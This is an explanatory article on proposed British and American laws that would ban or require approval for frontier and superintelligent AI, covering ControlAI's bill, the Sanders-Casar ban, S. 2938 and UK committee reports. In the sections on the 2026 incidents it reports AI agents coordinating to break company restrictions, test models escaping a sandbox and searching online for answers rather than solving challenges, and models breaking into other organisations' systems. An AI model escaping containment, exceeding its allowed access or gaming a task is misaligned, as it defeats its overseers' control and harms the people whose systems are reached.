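# Laws that would allow powerful AI systems to be built only when benefits outweigh manageable risks

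## What it means to make AI development conditional by law

A statutory precondition is a legal requirement that someone must meet before doing something. Drug companies must meet one before selling a medicine, and power companies must meet one before starting a nuclear reactor. Since 2023, campaigners, scientists and legislators have argued over whether AI companies should also have to meet one before training, using or releasing the most capable general-purpose models of the day, known as frontier AI.

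A company trains such a model by using specialised chips to make an enormous number of small adjustments to its parameters, also called weights. These are billions or trillions of numbers that together determine how the model responds, and no engineer writes them. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which the Berkeley computer scientist gave to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, calls the internals of these systems "largely impossible to understand". Any safety condition a legislature sets must therefore apply to a product that its makers cannot fully explain.

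As of early December 2026, no law in force makes the development of an AI system depend on a finding that its benefits exceed its risks. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). In the United States, the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, but it consists largely of voluntary measures such as audits (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The Trump administration may already require approval in practice, since *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require approval before release as in effect formalising what the administration already does. Congress has passed none of the three main frontier AI bills that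 paper lists, and lawyers at Crowell & Moring think divided government leaves the scope and timing of any new law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### The sentence of March 2023

The idea reached a wide audience through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 31,000 people have signed. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. They based this request on a general rule that labs should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. They said this confidence must be "well justified" and grow with the size of a system's potential effects.

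Fortune (2023) noted that the open letter's signatories wanted a verifiable pause but had not explained how anyone would verify it. Unlike an open letter, a statute has to specify such details, because a court must be able to tell who has broken it.

Twelve members of the European Parliament replied to the letter on 17 April 2023 in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). All of them were working on EU legislation on AI, according to Inquirer's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023), and they came from five political groups. They agreed with the letter's core message, which they described as the need for "significant political attention" to powerful AI. This is much milder than setting a condition on building it. They disagreed with some of the "more alarmist statements" and asked for a global summit instead of the pause the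 letter had requested.

The members came closer to the signatories' position on one point, however. The EU's AI Act, then still in draft, dealt with specific high-risk uses of AI, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The members therefore wanted extra rules for developing such models as well as deploying them. They did not specify what a developer would have to show before starting.

### Reading the sentence as a lawyer would

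The signatories' only measure of "powerful" was GPT-4, and a comparison with one company's product becomes outdated. Legislators have since tried other measures. One is a threshold for the number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One US bill would instead cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A third approach is based on what a system can do, such as help make a biological weapon.

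These measures become available at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists and count its revenue only after customers have paid for it. A law with a revenue test therefore cannot govern the start of training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises legislators to include a way to replace the measure itself, as well as update the number.

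The "we" who must be confident also needs defining. The signatories ruled out "unelected tech leaders", yet those leaders still largely decide. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company applies its own safety threshold and judges its own systems against it. The committee wants ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society accepts, using technical evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but has no statutory powers. The Future of Life Institute's later statement on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains), from September 2025, instead made the test broad scientific consensus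 together with strong public support.

A statute has to settle both how much danger is acceptable and how sure the decision-maker must be that a system is safe. The 2023 signatories wanted safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is a standard of certainty. The precedent they cited in a footnote, an OECD principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", is instead a limit on acceptable danger.

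The word "positive" raises the question of who gains. The Commons committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure covers AI as a whole in one country. A regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular model that hasn't been trained yet will do more good than harm, or whether the people who gain will be those who bear the risk.

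The word "and" in the sentence also matters because, read literally, it requires a system to pass two tests, so a system whose risks nobody can manage fails however large its benefits. Bommasani and colleagues instead recommend that policy balance benefits against material risks, which means a big enough benefit can justify a bigger risk.

"Manageable" has to allow for some risk, because some remains after every safeguard is in place (the residual risk), and someone has to decide how much is too much. The Commons committee found ten gaps in British safeguards, the first being that nobody has defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds. Whether a risk is manageable also depends on what the developer can still do about it, which changes over a model's life.

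### Four moments of control

A law can attach its condition at the start of training, at internal use, at release to customers, or at publication of the weights.

At the start of training, the state can still prevent the system from existing. The pause proposed in 2023 would have applied at this stage, and Russell suggested registering large training runs. But officials have nothing to test yet, so they must decide from forecasts and proxies, such as the planned amount of compute and the developer's record.

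Internal use begins when a developer puts its own trained model to work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. The model might write the company's software or help to build its successor. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones with little or no human involvement, could happen at this stage, out of public view. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November 2026 that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

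Customers usually access a model over the internet, while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Testers can examine the finished model before release, and the company can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once the weights are published, anyone can download, copy and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. The Commons committee therefore lists irreversible release as a separate gap.

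A condition on release therefore doesn't control whether a company builds a model. When the condition applies, the company has already trained the model and may have used it for months. Refusing release keeps the model from customers, but it doesn't stop the company from using it, a thief from stealing it, or the model from doing damage during a test. The revenue-based US bill mentioned above shows how easily drafters can miss this. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, one of several AI incidents in the summer of 2026. The breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, but the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

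British law has a wider version of the same gap. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, existing statutes apply mainly at deployment, and regulators cannot test a system before release or block it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the communications, data protection and equality regulators have no power to refuse a new AI product.

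A condition on release also slightly discourages development, because a company that expects a refusal has less reason to spend money on training. But that deterrent probably weakens as models become more useful to the companies that make them.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A system that nobody can assess stays unbuilt or unreleased if the developer carries the burden, but goes ahead if the state does.

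Russell put the burden of proof on the developer. In aviation, medicines and nuclear power, he told the senators, "it is for the provider to show" that a product meets the safety criteria, and if the provider cannot, "so be it". He also thought licensing need not be onerous, since some 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year even though restaurants there need about ten kinds of permit.

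Russell conceded that the analogy has a weak point, which is that those other industries have criteria to meet. A nuclear regulator can ask for a standard design with known safety properties, but in 2023 nobody knew how to write a criterion that would identify only the AI systems that pose an existential risk. Russell instead proposed basic requirements, such as that a system must not copy itself or break into other computers, and called them necessary but not sufficient. Developers can fairly object that no amount of testing proves a general-purpose system will never do serious harm, so a strict burden of proof amounts to a ban.

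Drafters can also divide the burden of proof. Under the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the British campaign group ControlAI, a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness, but the court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a listed AI skill, such as cyberattack. A minister could order an emergency halt with only a reasonable belief that the danger was material.

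### The tools a legislature has

A ban forbids a class of activity outright. ControlAI's bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, and intending to bring benefits would not be a defence. A licensing requirement forbids the activity until an authority permits it. A duty of care lets the developer go ahead but requires reasonable care to prevent harm, and courts usually examine that care only after something has gone wrong. A duty of care alone is therefore not a precondition for development. US Senate negotiators seem to have recognised this problem, since their draft bill combines such a duty with a power to block models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

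Other tools determine how much control legislators keep once the law is in place. With delegated legislation, they pass a framework and let a minister or agency write the detailed rules. Russell argued for this approach on the grounds that it is faster. The drafters of the EU's AI Act had to add a new section for large language models, which they had not considered when they began.

The drawback is weaker scrutiny, and how much weaker depends on the procedure. In the UK, rules under the affirmative procedure need a vote of approval in Parliament, while rules under the negative procedure stand unless Parliament objects. ControlAI's bill would require Parliament to vote on additions to its list of dangerous skills. The precautions developers must take would be set under the negative procedure, although the minister would first have to lay before Parliament a statement of the threats and the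 evidence.

Legislators can also reserve a decision for themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress. The charters would expire after ten years unless renewed, so companies would have to argue their case again. ControlAI's bill puts that burden on the government instead, because the expiry date applies to a restriction. An emergency direction lasts at most six months, and a minister who renews it must give Parliament reasons.

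Committee scrutiny is the mildest tool. Burnham made the remark about self-improvement to the Commons Liaison Committee, and also told it that AISI believes, though it is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Committees can put such statements on the public record and press ministers to act on them, but they cannot stop a training run.

### Four positions, and where they part

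Some people would ban the most dangerous systems regardless of any benefits. ControlAI's bill, now before Parliament, aims to do this, but it is a private member's bill of a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Others would allow a powerful system only with the government's approval. A third group would have developers set and publish their own limits and let outsiders check them, which is close to the "trust but verify" approach of Bommasani and colleagues. A fourth group thinks the law should impose no precondition.

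People disagree about values, such as whether benefits should count and how much risk is too much. They also disagree about facts, most importantly whether anyone can tell that a system is dangerous before it exists. If nobody can, an approval scheme would have little evidence on which to base decisions. Some people who accept this favor a ban, while others would leave developers alone. Other questions are whether parliament, ministers or a regulator should decide, and what that body could do to a company that ignored it.

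The last dispute is over whether one country's law would achieve anything while others keep building powerful AI. The UK's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, thinks it would not. He argues in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that frontier development happens in the United States, followed by China, and that Britain could lose access to the models if it made testing compulsory. The Commons committee also wants an international agreement, but insists that ministers should not wait for one before legislating at home.

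## The case for banning the most dangerous systems whatever their benefits

People who want a ban argue that no benefit can justify building superintelligence yet, because nobody knows how to control it and losing control could be permanent. In September 2026 legislators in London and Washington introduced two bills based on this argument, but the bills define superintelligence very differently.

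### Why supporters think benefits cannot settle the matter

Bernie Sanders, the independent Vermont senator behind the American bill, told reporters that it would be "irresponsible" to let AI companies carry on when their own leaders admit that control is slipping away from them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His main evidence is the run of AI incidents in the summer of 2026. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and how OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

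Human error contributed as much as the models did to some of these incidents. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, but they could reach the internet only because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The incidents are good evidence that companies sometimes lose control of their current models, but weaker evidence about far more capable systems, which nobody has observed. The companies also found out what had happened and could respond, whereas supporters of a ban fear that nobody would be able to do so with a superintelligent system.

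That fear is why permanence matters so much to the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the claim in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with techniques like today's would lead to human extinction. It then considers how governments should respond if the chance were "only" 10%, and proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until safeguards exist. Some prominent researchers give similar odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

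These numbers are personal judgements, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. But the argument does not depend on their accuracy. A 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 800 million people now alive, and a chance a hundred times smaller would still mean an expected loss of about eight million.

Supporters can accept that the benefits could be enormous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who backs the American bill, said that superintelligence might turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that people should not gamble on which. Larger benefits are a reason for caution as well as haste, because nobody will be left to enjoy them if superintelligence goes wrong, and most of them should still be available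 later if people wait.

The reasoning has two weak points. Waiting helps only if people use the time to learn how to control such systems, or at least whether they can. Waiting also harms people, since a cure that arrives twenty years late cannot help those who died in the meantime. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who introduced the American bill in the House, partly answers the second point by noting that the bill would not pause all AI. He told reporters he was excited about the "medical breakthroughs" the technology could bring. How much harm a ban would do depends on how many of those breakthroughs need superintelligence, which nobody knows.

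### Two conditions for lifting a ban

Strictly, the argument supports a temporary ban rather than a permanent one. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, follows this argument closely. Its signatories, including Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

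Neither condition mentions benefits. Benefits could still affect the second, because people deciding whether to support superintelligence would presumably ask what they stood to gain. But public support could not make up for a lack of scientific consensus, however great the promised gains.

The signatories did not specify who would declare that a consensus existed, or whether a poll, a referendum or a vote of legislators would count as buy-in. The scientific condition is also hard to meet, because scientists would have to agree about how a future project will turn out. A small group of respected dissenters might be enough to keep the ban in place. A legislature that wanted to use the two conditions would have to name a body to judge them and give it a rule for deciding when they are met.

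The British and American bills do not do this. ControlAI's draft sets no expiry date for its main prohibition and no procedure for lifting it. The American ban is also permanent, and Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that reversing it would require Congress to act again. Under both bills, the only test for lifting the ban would be whether a later legislature wanted to repeal it.

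### The British bill

The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped ControlAI draft its Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the bill to the Commons on 8 September 2026. The clause numbers and wording that follow come from the May draft.

Clause 3 defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to neutralise, get round or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The system need not be generally intelligent, so one that was good only at hacking could qualify if it could disable the police and the army's communications. A perfectly obedient system that would do this only on its owner's orders could also qualify, because the test concerns only what a system is able to do.

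This definition closely matches what supporters fear, but it is hard to apply in time because nobody can safely test whether a system would defeat the British state. ControlAI therefore added controls on three kinds of precursor, meaning things that bring such a system closer.

- Precursor resources (clause 4) are measurable inputs that are essential to building superintelligence. The minister would have to list compute, which the draft defines as the capacity of chips and machines designed mainly for AI work. Suppliers that the minister designates would have to record who uses it and, as far as they know, why.
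- Precursor skills (clause 5) are abilities that suggest a system is getting close. The draft names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money or credit, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", with no meaningful human control over the main steps.
- Precursor accelerants (clause 6) are research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely. The one the draft names is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training other AI systems without a person approving each important stage.

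Under the draft, the government would monitor resources, and developers would have to take precautions against improving the skills, for example by filtering their training data. Deliberately pursuing an accelerant would be a crime in itself.

Clause 7 creates two main offences, both of which carry a possible life sentence. The first is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. The second is showing reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Under clause 8, a person is reckless if there was a substantial risk and they either failed to consider it properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. Breaking the prescribed precautions normally establishes recklessness if the breach is connected with the risk.

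### What clause 7(3) does to a benefit test

Under clause 7(3), people accused of the intentional offence cannot defend themselves by showing that they meant to produce "benefits of any kind". Suppose a company sets out to build a system that could overpower the British state, expecting it to cure most cancers. Even if a court accepted the company's medical evidence, it would have to convict. Parliament would have weighed benefits against risks once, for the whole class of systems, and no judge or minister could weigh them again for a particular system.

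The clause also removes the part of the March 2023 sentence about manageable risk. A defendant cannot rely on having followed a voluntary code meant to limit the danger. In recklessness cases, the court must consider any extra precautions the defendant took against creating a superintelligence, but not those designed to manage its risks once it exists. ControlAI evidently holds that none of these risks is manageable at present, so a good safety plan for a superintelligence cannot excuse building it.

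Benefits could still matter in a recklessness case, because clause 7(3) applies only to the intentional offence. The test for recklessness is what a reasonable person would have done, and a defence lawyer could argue that a reasonable developer would accept a small risk for a large medical gain. The draft leaves open whether courts should consider this argument. If they did, companies would in effect have a benefit test, but they would learn the result only at trial.

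### The bill's progress

The bill as introduced seems to keep the draft's main design. The definition Mondaq quotes from it differs from the draft's by one word ("capability" instead of "capabilities"), and the bill still provides for monitoring and restricting precursors. The details of the offences may have changed between May and September.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November 2026. It is unclear whether MPs reached the bill that day. Mondaq had thought the bill unlikely to get much further without government support. Sobel presents it as a way to make the government reckon with the threat, and wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency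 in 2027.

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban any system that meets either of two definitions. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, summarises the first as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second as a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second resembles the British definition, although it concerns humanity as a whole. The first has no counterpart in the British draft because it depends only on cognitive performance.

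The sponsors narrowed the first definition before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across "most domains", rather than just match it, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

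Casar told reporters that the bill would ban systems showing "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan, however, describes the ability to self-modify as a warning sign listed in the bill's summary, which is much milder than a ban. The difference matters a great deal for deception, because any chatbot that can write a convincing lie arguably has that ability already.

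The bill would also impose an immediate pause on systems below superintelligence that are trained with 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies could then build advanced systems with the department's permission. The bill would therefore ban superintelligence, but the public could still benefit from less powerful systems that the department approved.

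A pause that ends only when an agency is ready could last a long time. A president who disliked the rules could delay appointments, but that would prolong the pause, so an administration that wanted AI companies to move quickly would have a reason to staff the agency. An administration that wanted to stop the companies could extend the pause by leaving posts empty.

The Republican-controlled Congress was never likely to pass the bill, and President Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Landes reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, then called for the same pause, agency and ban. The bill is still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would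 have to reintroduce it. They would also need to persuade people who share their fears but prefer other remedies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the two sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

### Stopping the buildings instead

Six months earlier, on 25 March, Sanders had introduced a blunter measure, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the country. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, announced it with him. The bill covers sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as those that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

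The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. The government would have to review AI products before release to make sure they were "safe and effective". The economic gains would have to reach workers as well as owners. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and local communities would need the power to refuse them.

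Under the British approach, clause 7(3) makes benefits irrelevant, whereas the moratorium would continue until Congress had guaranteed that ordinary people would share in them. The word "effective", which American law also applies to medicines, suggests that a product would have to do some good as well as avoid harm.

The bill would protect against superintelligence only indirectly, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, and better algorithms could get more out of the same machines. Its practical attraction is that officials can see a building site for themselves, whereas they would have to rely on developers or inspectors to detect a model's capabilities.

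### One model under both bills

A model could match people at most office tasks, such as drafting contracts, keeping accounts and writing software, but be unable to resist shutdown.

The British ban on superintelligence would probably not cover a system that anyone can turn off. Clause 3 does not mention shutdown, but such a system would have difficulty neutralising the army or the police. The exception would be a model that could do grave damage before anyone turned it off. Even if the finished system were legal, some of its training might not be, because the draft would require precautions against ordinary abilities that are likely to carry over into a listed skill. For example, the ability to write software is close to the ability to break into it, and a model that can run a business can acquire money.

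Whether the American proposal would ban this model depends on the version. The summary of 3 September would have banned it permanently because it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, even though it is easy to turn off. The definition of 23 September does not cover it, because it matches human performance but does not exceed it. The model is also unlikely to meet the alternative definition, since a model that cannot prevent its own shutdown is poorly placed to disempower humanity. If it took 10^25 operations to train, which is likely for a model this capable, development would have to pause until the new department had its rules in place. If Casar's account of the precursor characteristics is right, the ability to deceive might still be enough to ban it.

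So neither bill's main definition covers the model. But if the next version were slightly better than people at most kinds of mental work, the American ban would apply, even if that version were just as easy to turn off. Sanders and Casar say they want to stop machines that humans cannot control, but their first definition does not measure control. The definition does have a practical advantage, because testers can compare a model's performance with people's, whereas the British test depends on a judgement about what a system could do to the state.

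### Would the precursor clauses catch ordinary research?

Security companies deliberately train AI systems to break into networks so that they can find weaknesses before criminals do. Under the British draft, work designed to materially improve a system's ability to break into networks autonomously counts as work designed to facilitate superintelligence, with no exemption for defensive work. Good intentions are no defence, and clause 7(3) also rules out arguing that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes. On a literal reading, an engineer who builds an autonomous tool for testing hospital networks could face the same charge as someone trying to build a superintelligence.

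Engineers have long used programs that try many designs for a neural network and keep the best. The ban on automated AI research may also cover such a program if it picks designs that nobody approved in advance.

The drafters can reply only by pointing to the limits they wrote into the text, some of which help. Clause 5 does not cover a hacking tool that a human expert directs step by step, because the system does not exercise the skill independently. Researchers can stay outside clause 6 by approving each important stage themselves. Ministers would have to show that the precautions they prescribed went no further than the threats required, and the burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk.

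Other limits are narrower than they seem. The reasonable-person test applies only to recklessness, so it does not help an engineer who improves the skill on purpose. The proportionality rules apply to the prescribed precautions, not the main offence. A separate defence covers individuals who did not intend to take part in prohibited work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. It does not protect the engineer testing hospital networks, who knows what the tool is for.

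Parliament could solve much of this by exempting authorised security work. But someone would then have to decide which projects do enough good to justify making AI systems better at breaking into computers, which is the kind of weighing clause 7(3) was meant to prevent.

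## The case for requiring government approval

Supporters of government approval want an official body to weigh each AI system's benefits against its risks, which a ban does not require. They argue that benefits and risks differ from one system to the next, so a single rule for a whole class will stop some systems that would have done good and allow others that do harm. An examiner who reviews each system separately can distinguish the good from the harmful, but this is only useful if the law lets the examiner refuse approval.

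Anthropic's Mythos model is both useful and dangerous because it can find flaws in software. An Anthropic executive told MPs that it was finding "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The software's owners can repair the flaws, but a criminal with the same model could exploit them. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos only to selected partners, and in June 2026 it released a different version without the cybersecurity abilities, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New* reports. A regulator could make a similar arrangement a condition of approval, whereas banning models that can find such flaws would also take the tool away from defenders.

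Anthropic made that decision alone, with no regulator involved. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that the public is relying on "the discretion of a small number of executives".

Some supporters think officials should get involved well before release. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) bases this view on the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing unreleased models on hacking challenges inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and looked for answers online instead of solving the challenges. Nobody was monitoring them, and they had enough time and computing power to keep trying until they escaped.

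MacCarthy and Beier also explain why companies don't slow down on their own. Each fears that a rival will keep going and gain a permanent lead, so they all press ahead despite the risks. A legal requirement reduces that fear, at least between companies in the same country, because it holds back the rival too.

### What two British committees want

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, is the most detailed British proposal of this kind. The ten gaps it identifies, as the Society for Computers & Law (SCL) lists them, are in effect the things an examiner would need but does not have.

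Britain has no definition of unacceptable harm, so an examiner would have no standard to apply. Officials have no legal right of access to models, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, companies do not have to report incidents or near misses, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are weak. High-risk systems can be deployed without a safety assessment, the government has no power to halt unsafe work, and there are too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed. It is also unclear who is liable for harm and how victims can get redress.

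The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to fill these gaps. A new regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service already in use if its risks cannot be controlled. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. They would also face reassessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or uses changed materially, because companies often update models after releasing them and an assessment can soon be out of date.

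The regulator would be separate from AISI, which would supply technical evidence. This separation may make companies more open with AISI, since it could not punish them. But the regulator would have to either depend on AISI's expertise or compete with AISI and the companies for the same few specialists.

The MPs had heard some evidence that a company's own safety assessment can stop a release. LBC reports that OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told them the company had scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the assessment and made the decision. Former employees of AI companies also told the committee that commercial pressure and restrictive contracts can discourage staff from raising concerns.

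Requiring developers to get permission is a stronger control than giving a regulator the power to block systems. If a regulator can only block, developers may go ahead until it objects, so systems get through by default when the regulator is overworked. Under a permission requirement, those systems would have to wait. The Commons committee mostly wants powers to block, although it also wants compulsory assessments before high-risk systems are deployed.

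The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, went further in September 2026. It wants systems that pose a high risk to human rights to need prior approval. After a public consultation on the details, some uses would be illegal, potentially including subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling. Low-risk systems would face lighter rules. A single statutory body would oversee these rules, issue codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Sophie Sheldon, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, compares this kind of framework to the EU's AI Act in ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

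The two committees are concerned with different dangers. The human rights committee worries about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, as well as systems that escape control. A fairly simple program that decides who receives welfare payments could therefore need approval, but a scheme designed only for frontier AI would not cover it because it is far less capable than a frontier model.

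Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, presented the superintelligence ban to the Commons in the same month. The two positions are compatible because Parliament could ban one class of systems and require approval for others. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee also insists in its report that neither a new law nor a new regulator should compromise AI's potential to generate growth.

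The government has so far proposed weaker measures than either committee wants. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. No law requires companies to accept the evaluation. Burnham also wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.

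### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

A testing requirement is easily mistaken for an approval requirement, as coverage of one American bill shows. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that the bill would prohibit deploying a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), contains no such criteria.

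The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders and Casar bill. The Department of Energy would set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and weights. Section 4(b) would bar anyone from deploying a covered system without complying with both duties.

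Suppose a company takes part fully, and the testers find that its model gives expert help with biological weapons. The department must give the company a formal report identifying the risk and develop recommendations for containing such risks. But the company has done everything section 4 requires, so it could release the model the next day. It might not even have to wait for the report, because the bill requires participation but doesn't require testing to finish before release. A company that refused to take part, however, could not release even a harmless model and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

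The bill doesn't bar training. It defines "deploy" as giving people outside the company access, so a developer could keep using a model internally whatever the tests found. The duty to take part may start long before deployment, though, because the definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run". Officials could therefore learn about a model while it was still in training and fine a developer who refused to cooperate, but they could not order the training to stop.

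Turning the programme into a pass-or-fail test would be difficult without rewriting some definitions. Testers must estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term includes any loss-of-control scenario, including one in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or goes beyond the scope its operators intended. Every current chatbot does these things sometimes, so a rule that failed any system likely to cause an incident would fail them all. Congress would have to decide which incidents were serious enough to count, and how likely they could be before a system failed.

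Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have wanted evidence before making that decision. Hawley said the bill would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". The Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. S. 2938 is therefore better understood as preparation for an approval law. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, it will lapse in early January.

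In May 2026, Hatheway objected to a White House plan to review models before release, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Her objection also applies to S. 2938, though the bill would at least make the review compulsory and give officials access to the weights. In June, President Trump signed an order that relied on companies giving the government access voluntarily.

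### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to that order by calling for stronger regulation. In June he wrote that frontier models should be tested as aeroplanes are, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail, according to Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. By 30 November, after the summer's incidents, he wanted officials to have power over training and internal use as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law with five elements. It would cover only frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which sets out the details.

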